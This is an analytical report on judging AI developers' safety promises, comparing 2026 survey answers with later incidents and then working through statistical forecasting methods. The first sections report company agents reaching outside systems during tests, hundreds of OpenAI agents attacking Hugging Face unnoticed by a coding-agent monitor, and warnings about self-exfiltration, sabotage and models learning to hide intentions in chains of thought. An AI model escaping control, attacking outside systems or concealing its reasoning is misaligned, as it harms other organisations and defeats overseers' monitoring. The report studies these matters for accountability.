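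### What the companies said about internal use

Between July and September 2026, it emerged that agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had reached outside systems during tests or training. These incidents mostly don't show which of the spring answers were false, because the institute had asked about something else.

The survey's three questions on internal use covered only "broad deployment", which the form defined as many teams having access to a model for normal use. "Development access", in which specific teams test a model or develop it further, was a separate category. The incidents happened during tests or training, so a company could have answered every question truthfully and still have had weak controls on those activities.

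In the 2026 table, only OpenAI and Z.ai described the testing and safeguards they required for broad internal use. For the other companies, the Future of Life Institute collected relevant statements from their public documents. The next table lists those statements beside OpenAI's survey answer.

| Company | What it had declared | Did this cover tests and training? | Does an agent reaching an outside system show it was false? |
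|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A monitor watches all standard internal coding agents | Not as worded | No |
| Anthropic | It will collect logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for problems | Yes, once achieved | No, it was a goal |
| Google DeepMind | It will add safeguards if it judges the risk from internal use of certain models unacceptable | Only for high-risk internal use | No, it depended on that judgement |
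| Meta | It will regularly assess the risk of catastrophe from internal use | Possibly | No, it promised an assessment |

Anthropic's statement had the widest scope, and it would have been the most useful to test if the company had said when it would reach its goal. The other three statements did not rule out the kind of incident that happened.

We can't test the answers on framework status against the incidents either, because all four companies had agents that reached outside systems, whether they had called their frameworks fully implemented or still in progress. To see whether better answers go with fewer incidents, we would need some companies that had none. Z.ai isn't among the four, but its safeguards may not be the reason, because a company that looks less carefully or discloses less will also appear to have fewer incidents.

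### OpenAI and the attack on Hugging Face

The July attack on Hugging Face allows a closer comparison. OpenAI had said in the spring that it monitored its internal coding agents with a system built on one of its most capable reasoning models. The system had access to everything the agents wrote, including their *chains of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts. It alerted the company to actions that might go against a user's intentions or break security rules.

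OpenAI had said that the monitor ran across "all standard internal coding agent deployments". The July attack involved hundreds of agents in a test, which is not a standard deployment of a coding assistant, so it doesn't show that OpenAI's answer was false. But even if the answer was true, it gave little reason to expect that the monitor would protect against an attack during such a test.

A forecaster can allow for this by estimating coverage separately. If there is a 95% chance that a monitor works as described, but it covers only 60% of the activity that could cause harm, there is about a 57% chance that it works and covers the activity where something goes wrong. Both numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that harm is equally likely wherever agents are running. Asking OpenAI whether it was telling the truth would help only with estimating whether the monitor works as described.

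Other parts of OpenAI's answer did give some warning. OpenAI wrote that a model inclined to copy itself out of the company's control or sabotage its research "could plausibly succeed" if it had strong hacking skills and could act alone for long periods. It also said it was speeding up work on evaluations, safeguards and operating procedures. A careful reader would have concluded that OpenAI considered its internal controls unfinished, and would have raised their estimate of the chance of some loss of control. But they could not have predicted from the answer that the trouble would start in a test or reach another company.

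OpenAI also said that outsiders finished testing o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, its flagship models in the survey's three editions, only after broad use inside the company had begun. The institute's reviewers recommended that outside testing be finished before broad internal use begins. Earlier outside testing might not have prevented the July attack, which itself took place during a test. OpenAI's first answer was one of the survey's better predictors of later practice, since by the company's own account it did the same with the next two models.

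The same goes for OpenAI's repeated answer that it had no written policy of notifying outside authorities about a model above its risk threshold, and for xAI's two statements that it had no formal risk requirements for internal use. A company has little reason to invent a weakness when reviewers will grade its answers. Admissions are therefore more credible than claims of good practice, although a handful of answers from two companies is too few to tell how much more.

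OpenAI's wording on emergency response grew firmer before the attack. In Summer 2025 it said it was still working on procedures specific to AI safety incidents. By winter it counted them among its formal response plans, and it repeated this in 2026. It also said it could quickly withdraw a model worldwide, citing its withdrawal of an overly flattering update to GPT-4o. OpenAI dated that withdrawal "within the last year" in both 2025 editions and "last year" in 2026, and gave no more recent example.

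Yet OpenAI learned of the July attack only from Hugging Face. This doesn't prove that it lacked response plans, since a company can't respond to an emergency it hasn't noticed. The form listed five measures: withdrawing a model, restricting what it can do, holding a drill, naming an incident commander and keeping contacts in government. It didn't list detecting an incident. Z.ai ticked all five in 2026, but a forecaster could learn just as little from its answer about how soon it would notice a problem.

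### Dismissals after contact with evaluators

OpenAI also said in 2026 that its whistleblowing policy forbade retaliation. Two of the employees it dismissed that October said they were dismissed because of their contact with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this explanation.

The ticked options aren't detailed enough to show whether the policy covered them. OpenAI chose the option for "full" protection of staff who go to outsiders such as regulators, journalists or campaign groups when internal channels fail, but in its comment it mentioned only disclosures to government agencies that enforce laws. It also said that its confidentiality clauses could limit some public disclosures, with exceptions for reports made internally or to regulators. An outside evaluator is neither a regulator nor part of the company. OpenAI listed an independent third party among those who can receive reports under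 the policy, but it's unclear whether an evaluator would qualify.

So the dismissals don't show that the answer was false. They would do so only if the two employees are right about the reason and the policy protected that kind of contact. The comments did suggest where a conflict might arise. A forecaster who read them would have been less confident that staff could safely talk to evaluators than one who saw only "full" protection.

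### When conduct went further than the answers

Some companies later did more than they had declared. In each edition, the institute asked companies whether they agreed with three principles about models' reasoning. One was that developers should be careful about training that rewards or penalises what a model writes in its chain of thought, because such training may teach the model to hide its intentions. Another was that developers should disclose this training. OpenAI agreed with the first all three times but never with the second.

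In May 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally graded the chains of thought of some models it had already released. It said it had corrected the training process and found no clear evidence that the models' reasoning had become harder to monitor. OpenAI had thus accidentally broken a principle it supported and then followed one it had not endorsed, so predictions based on its survey answers would have been wrong in both cases.

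OpenAI's account of its work with METR held up better. In the spring, OpenAI said that METR had not evaluated GPT-5.5, partly because the two were already piloting longer-term assessments of AI research ability and loss of control. In November, METR became one of OpenAI's embedded assessors. This was easier to predict than whether OpenAI would keep a new promise, because the collaboration had already begun when OpenAI mentioned it. OpenAI also said the assessments would happen at regular intervals, but it is too early to check that.

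OpenAI disclosed more about the attack on Hugging Face than its survey answers required. It had no written duty to notify anyone, and the survey question concerned models above a risk threshold, not incidents, but it still published reports on the attack. However, if California's complaint is right, OpenAI had disclosed only a minority of the incidents in which it lost control of agents. In that case, the best forecast would have been that OpenAI would disclose some incidents but far from all, and none of the survey answers would have led a reader to predict that.

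Some developers also paused work by themselves after the summer's incidents, despite the weakened pledges. Their declarations gave little reason to expect this. Anthropic, OpenAI and the chief executive of Google DeepMind had recently said they supported slowing or pausing development, but the Future of Life Institute noted that each wanted rivals in several countries to stop at the same time, and that none had committed to going first.

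The pauses of 2026, which came after companies' own agents got into outside systems, are good evidence that developers will interrupt their work after an embarrassing failure. They are much weaker evidence that developers would stop because a test suggested danger, as safety frameworks once promised. When a company pauses after such a failure, the harm has already occurred, the public is watching, and the company needs time to fix the fault before it can safely continue. Under the old pledges, a developer would have had to stop because of a test result while its rivals carried on.

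## How far can a forecast be corrected with so few comparable records?

Outsiders can check the companies' survey answers against only a handful of outcomes, and most developers have no more than a few completed promises of any kind. Statistical methods can make better use of such short records, but they all depend on assumptions about how alike the developers and their promises are.

### What a short record can rule out

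Suppose a developer has kept all five of its promises that have come due. Its failure rate so far is zero, but a developer that breaks a third of its promises in the long run would still keep the first five about 13% of the time. So a forecaster needs to know how high the long-run failure rate could be before five kept promises in a row would be a surprise. If *f* is that rate and the promises are independent of one another, the chance of keeping all *n* is (1 − *f*)^*n*. If we call anything with a chance below 5% a surprise, then

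highest plausible failure rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For five promises, this limit is 45%. Statisticians call it a one-sided 95% bound because the method sets the limit too low at most 5% of the time.

| Promises kept, with none broken | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |

A developer would have to keep 59 promises in a row to bring the 95% upper confidence limit on its rate of broken promises down to 5%, but the White House asked each company for only eight.

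A mixed record leaves just as much uncertainty. Of the 13 companies that had no safety framework when they signed the Seoul commitments, six had published a full one by METR's count. The 95% interval around that 46% base rate runs from 19% to 75%, which is too wide to show whether the industry keeps most of its promises.

### Why 480 scores are not 480 records

The 480 scores from Wang and colleagues cover only 16 companies, with 30 scores for each. A company with a large safety team and a habit of publishing will do well on many indicators at once, so its 30 scores partly measure the same thing 30 times. The *within-company correlation* describes how strongly one of a company's scores predicts another, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). The standard correction is

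equivalent number of independent scores = total ÷ (1 + (scores per company − 1) × correlation).

With an assumed correlation of 0.2, the 480 scores are equivalent to 480 ÷ 6.8, or about 71, independent scores. The margin of error around the 53% average grows from about 4.5 percentage points to about 12. Scoring more indicators would hardly help, because even a thousand for each of the 16 companies would be equivalent to only about 80 independent scores.

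The correlation of 0.2 is an assumption, but the published averages make a correlation near zero implausible. If each score were independent, with a 53% chance of success, the companies' totals would have a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%. That difference alone produces a standard deviation of 16 points, even if all the companies within each group had scored the same. It implies a correlation of at least 0.07, at which the 480 scores carry about as much information as 158 independent scores.

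The same problem affects the developer with five kept promises. If the outcomes have a correlation of 0.2, because all five promises depended on the same executives and budget, they provide less evidence than three independent promises would. The highest plausible failure rate then rises from 45% to roughly 66%.

### Combining a developer's record with the group's

A forecaster with a short record could ignore it and use the group's rate, or ignore the group and use the record. *Partial pooling* is a compromise that estimates one developer's rate by combining its own record with that of a wider group. A simple version is

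forecast = (*k* × *m* + *s*) ÷ (*k* + *n*).

Here *m* is the group's rate, and the developer has kept *s* of its *n* promises. The weight *k* has the same effect as adding *k* promises, kept at the group's rate, to the developer's record. With *m* at 53% and *k* at 4, a developer that has kept five out of five gets a forecast of 79% instead of 100%, and one that has broken all five gets 24% instead of 0%. A developer with no record gets the group's 53%, and the group's rate affects the forecast less as the developer's record grows.

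The more developers differ in how reliably they keep their promises, the smaller *k* should be, because a few of a developer's own promises are then a better guide than the group's average. In the standard model behind this formula, *k* equals (1 ÷ correlation) − 1, where the correlation is the within-company one used earlier. A correlation of 0.2 gives a *k* of 4, and the minimum of 0.07 gives a *k* of about 13. A *k* of 20 would need a correlation below 0.05, so it probably relies too heavily on the group.

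### A worked forecast: Meta's reporting protocols

In the Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey, Meta wrote that it "is developing further protocols to report any instances of non-compliance" with its safety framework. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* contains the same statement. The protocols will let employees report confidentially, and anonymously if they choose, with regular updates and explicit protection from retaliation. Neither document gives a date for the protocols.

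The word "developing" makes Meta's statement hard to score. Stelling and colleagues found this wording common in safety frameworks, where companies tend to commit to developing safeguards instead of specifying them. The statement is literally true as long as someone is working on the protocols, even if nobody ever finishes them. A forecaster has to choose a more definite outcome, such as finished protocols that employees can use.

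The question still needs careful wording, because a loose version may already have an answer. Meta also told the institute that its existing whistleblowing policy explicitly covers violations of its framework, so it has already answered whether its employees can report a breach at all. The question should therefore be about the new part, a finished protocol with the reporting channels, updates and protections that the framework describes.

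California's *SB 53* requires large frontier developers to give employees an internal process for anonymously reporting violations of the act and any "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" from a catastrophic risk. Meta used nearly the same words to describe what its further protocols would cover. The law had been in force for months when Meta answered. Assuming the law applies to Meta, either the existing policy already met this duty and the new protocols would add to it, or Meta was still building something the law required. Either way, Meta has a stronger reason to finish the protocols than it would if its promise were purely voluntary.

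A forecaster must also decide what evidence to accept. Meta publishes only a summary of its whistleblowing policy, in its code of conduct, so the new protocols could be in use without outsiders knowing. Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute in late 2025 that it was working on a plan for controlling advanced AI, and in 2026 that it had an unpublished one. With only the company's word as evidence, outsiders can't tell whether it finished anything.

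The forecaster could therefore ask whether, by 30 November 2027, there will be public documentation of finished protocols for reporting breaches of Meta's framework. The text of the protocols would count, as would a detailed account from a regulator or auditor, but Meta merely saying that they exist would not. If Meta drops or weakens the promise first, the forecaster records the promise as rewritten, not as kept or broken.

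The deadline is about 18 months after the survey closed. That is similar to the period behind the 53% rate, since most signatories of the White House commitments had 15 to 17 months before Wang and colleagues stopped collecting evidence. Meta also says it will review its framework at least once a year, which should give it at least one occasion to report that the work is done. As of December 2026, there appeared to be no public notice that the protocols were finished, so the question was still open.

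There are few close precedents. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reported that OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024, a few months after a public row over its non-disclosure agreements, and that Anthropic was about to publish its own. Anthropic has since published its policy for reporting breaches of its framework. These two successes are weak evidence that companies keep such promises. OpenAI acted after a scandal, not because a promise had come due. Both cases are known because the companies published something, and a company that quietly gave up on such a policy would be hard to find. Even if the two cases were a fair sample, the failure rate could plausibly be as high as 78%.

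Meta's own record is also hard to count. It published a safety framework before the Seoul deadline. In a post about how it builds and tests advanced AI, Meta promised reports on its risk assessments and deployment decisions, and it has published one on its Muse Spark model. But its score of zero for protecting model weights doesn't show whether it broke that promise. The calculation uses an invented record of two promises kept out of three so that we don't have to decide such cases.

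With the 53% average as the group's rate and a *k* of 4, the forecast is

(4 × 0.53 + 2) ÷ (4 + 3) = 4.12 ÷ 7 = 59%.

Raising *k* to 20 lowers the forecast to 55%. If the forecaster keeps *k* at 4 but uses the 17% average for protecting model weights as the group's rate, the forecast falls to 38%.

These figures apply to the whole 18 months, and by December 2026 six of those months had passed without any sign of the protocols. If Meta were equally likely to publish at any time in the period, a third of the 59% chance would have fallen in those six months, leaving about 39%. The chance for the remaining year would then be 39 ÷ (39 + 41), or about 49%. The drop should be smaller if Meta is more likely to publish alongside its yearly review, since silence before the review would then be only weak evidence that it won't publish.

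A successful outcome would show only that the protocols exist. In a letter to Meta, Grassley (2026), a US senator, cited an allegation that the company had dismissed two anonymous whistleblowers after they cooperated with his office and the Senate Judiciary Committee. The allegation is unproven, but a company could publish a protection against retaliation and then ignore it. It is also uncertain whether reports would lead to action, because they would all go to the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk, among others, and those two officials also decide whether a model is safe to deploy. Forecasting how Meta treats people who speak up would require a separate question.

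### Which group should Meta belong to?

Changing *k* from 4 to 20 moved the forecast by four points, while changing the group moved it by 21. The next table shows the same calculation for five groups, using the same invented record of two out of three.

| Reference class | Group's rate (*m*) | Forecast with *k* = 4 | Forecast with *k* = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, all companies and indicators | 53% | 59% | 55% |
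| White House commitments, protecting model weights | 17% | 38% | 23% |
| White House commitments, Frontier Model Forum members | 74% | 71% | 73% |
| Seoul deadline, companies without a framework when they signed | 46% | 55% | 49% |
| Corporate climate targets due in 2020, reported as met | 61% | 63% | 62% |

The forecasts span 33 points when *k* is 4 and 50 points when *k* is 20. Relying more on the group keeps a forecaster from reading too much into three promises, but it makes the forecast depend more on which group the forecaster picked.

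Each group has strengths and weaknesses as a comparison. Protecting model weights resembles a reporting protocol in that both happen inside the company and outsiders rarely see them. But Wang and colleagues point out that some signatories largely don't develop models, so a promise to protect weights barely applied to them, and their scores of zero lower the average. Using the 23% from the paper's table of scores would raise the forecast from 38% to 42%. The Forum members are the companies most like Meta, but Meta is one of the six, so its scores would help set the group's rate and might count again in its own record. The Seoul companies had a firm deadline and a document that anyone could look for, whereas Meta's promise has no deadline. The climate targets provide a much larger sample, but they come from other industries and the data come mostly from the firms' own reports.

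Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*. Any event belongs to many classes, the outcome is more common in some than in others, and the event itself doesn't determine which class to use. The problem is most obvious when probability is defined as a frequency, but Alan Hájek argued in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007) that versions of it also arise under the other main interpretations, including the view that probabilities are degrees of belief. If he is right, a forecaster who relies on judgement instead of statistics still faces the problem, because the judgement also depends on which features of the case seem relevant.

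Narrowing the reference class doesn't solve the problem either. The ideal class for Meta's promise might be undated promises by AI developers to create an internal reporting channel that the law partly requires, and that class may contain no other case. A forecaster can at least choose the class before calculating the result and publish the results for the other plausible classes. Choosing it after seeing the table can make almost any figure between 23% and 73% look carefully derived.

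### Giving old and distant cases less weight

Instead of accepting or rejecting a group outright, a forecaster can count its cases at a discount. Joseph Ibrahim and Ming-Hui Chen (2000) set out a general way to do this in *Power Prior Distributions for Regression Models*. The forecaster gives the older data a weight *a* between 0 and 1, where 0 ignores them and 1 treats them like new data. (The name comes from the mathematics, which raises the likelihood of the older data to the power *a*.) For promises that are either kept or broken, and with no other prior information, the method reduces to

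forecast = (*s* + *a* × *s*₀) ÷ (*n* + *a* × *n*₀),

where the older group kept *s*₀ of its *n*₀ promises. If each of the 13 Seoul cases counts as 0.3 of one of Meta's own, they add 1.8 kept promises out of 3.9. With the invented record of two out of three, the forecast is 3.8 ÷ 6.9, or 55%. This is partial pooling with a *k* of 3.9, so the method gives *k* a concrete meaning: the number of older cases multiplied by how much each one counts.

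It also shows that a large, distant group can easily outweigh a small, relevant one. If each of the 1,041 firms in the climate study counts as a tenth of a case, together they count as 104 promises, and Meta's three make up less than 3% of the total. To reach a *k* of 4, a forecaster would have to count each firm as about 0.004 of a case. Few people can reliably judge whether an airline's emissions target is 0.1 or 0.004 times as informative as a promise by Meta.

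With plenty of new data, a forecaster can estimate *a* from how well the old data agree with the new. Three promises are far too few for that, so the practical option is to try several values of *a* and see whether the forecast changes enough to matter.

A forecaster might discount older promises in the same way, halving a promise's weight for every year since it came due. Suppose a developer kept four promises that came due three years ago and broke one that has just come due. If all five count equally, the developer has kept 80% of its promises. With halving, the four old promises together count as half a promise and the new one counts in full, so the rate drops to 33%. That may be right if the company has changed its leadership or its policy, but the estimate now rests on the equivalent of one and a half promises.

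Forecasters could get more recent cases by following promises that come due often. Meta says it will publish a preparedness report, which describes a model's risks and safeguards, with every frontier model it releases, closed or open. At four releases a year, that promise would come due 20 times in five years. But if the outcomes had a correlation of 0.2, they would provide only about as much information as four independent outcomes. Learning the outcomes of other kinds of promise would help more. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report about six months after making commitments, listing what they did for each. These reports would still be the companies' own accounts, but they would give forecasters something to check for every promise, including those that don't interest journalists.

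### What no formula can correct

A past rate is useful only if the conditions behind it still hold. Companies faced no penalty for breaking the promises they made to the White House in 2023. SB 53 now lets California fine developers that break their own frameworks. Covered developers must also report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days and within 24 hours if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to METR's *Frontier AI regulations*. The 53% therefore reflects conditions that no longer apply to developers covered by the law.

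Competition can change the rate for every developer at once, because several frameworks now let companies adjust their safeguards to what rivals do. A forecaster who treated each developer's past record as separate evidence would miss this, because all the records come from before the change.

If a promise has never been tested, *n* is zero and the partial pooling formula returns the group's rate. That is reasonable when other developers have faced the same test. But a promise to stop training a dangerous model while rivals carry on has few if any precedents that a forecaster could score. The group's rate would have to come from easier promises, such as publishing a document. Adding more of those would make the estimate look more precise, but no more relevant to the harder promise.

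Hidden conduct affects both the forecast and the record. If Meta finished its protocols but kept them private, the forecaster would record the promise as unfulfilled, and that mistake would lower the next forecast for Meta through *s*. Recording more promises wouldn't solve this problem, just as a bigger survey doesn't narrow Manski's limits on what yes-or-no answers can reveal.

Developers may also change their answers because they know the answers affect their grades, and the multiple-choice options make it fairly easy to guess which ones the Future of Life Institute prefers. Suppose five of ten developers tick a box for a planned safeguard, and four of those five go on to adopt it. A forecaster concludes that a developer who ticks the box has an 80% chance of adopting the safeguard. The next year, three more developers tick the box because ticks seem to earn better grades, but still only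 four adopt the safeguard. The old correction would have predicted 6.4 adoptions from the eight ticks.

Scores based on public documents have a similar weakness. Wang and colleagues considered it fairer to let companies control their scores by deciding what to publish, but a company that learns how the scoring works can then raise its score just by describing what it already does. A forecaster would be wrong to treat this gain in transparency as a change in conduct.

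Being scored, like answering a survey, can also improve a company's conduct, which would make the old correction too pessimistic. Published grades alone can't show whether a company improved its practice or just its answers. An auditor could tell the difference by checking a few randomly chosen answers each year, and companies would have less reason to embellish any answer if they didn't know which ones would be checked.

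### When a rough correction is still worth making

Even with so few records, a rough correction is useful if it predicts better than taking a developer's promise at face value. Someone who doesn't correct the promise still has to decide how far to believe it, and many readers will believe it fully.

We can work out when it does. If a promise has a true chance *p* of coming true and the forecaster gives it a probability *x*, the expected Brier score, where lower is better, is

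*p* × (1 − *p*) + (*x* − *p*)².

The first part is the same for everyone, so the forecast closer to the true chance does better on average. Taking a declaration at face value means forecasting 100%. The corrected forecast of 59% does better than that whenever the true chance is below about 80%, the midpoint between the two. Even the 38% forecast, from the least favourable group in the table, does better than face value if the true chance is below 69%, so the correction can be a long way off and still be an improvement.

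If the true chance is 59%, the corrected forecast is only slightly better than always forecasting 50%. Its expected score is 0.242, compared with 0.25 for the 50% forecast and 0.41 for taking the promise at face value (lower is better). Nearly all the improvement over face value therefore comes from not treating the promise as certain, and very little comes from the formula. If the true chance is below about 54%, the 50% forecast does better than the corrected one.

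Taking a promise at face value works better than correcting the forecast when the promise is nearly sure to be kept, perhaps because it takes little effort, the law requires it or the work is almost finished. Meta's protocols could be such a case if the question were only whether they will exist. Suppose the legal duty makes that 90% likely. Taking the promise at face value would then score 0.10, and the corrected forecast of 59% would score 0.19, where lower is better. The 59% is based mostly on records of voluntary promises, so applying it to a legal duty would make the forecast worse.

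Whether the remaining uncertainty matters depends on the decision. Suppose a government would rely on Meta's promise without further checks only if the promise had at least a 90% chance of being kept. Every forecast in the table is well below that, so the government should ask for evidence whichever group it prefers. If 50% were enough, some of the forecasts would justify relying on the promise and others would not. The government would then learn more by asking Meta for a copy of the protocols than by refining the calculation.
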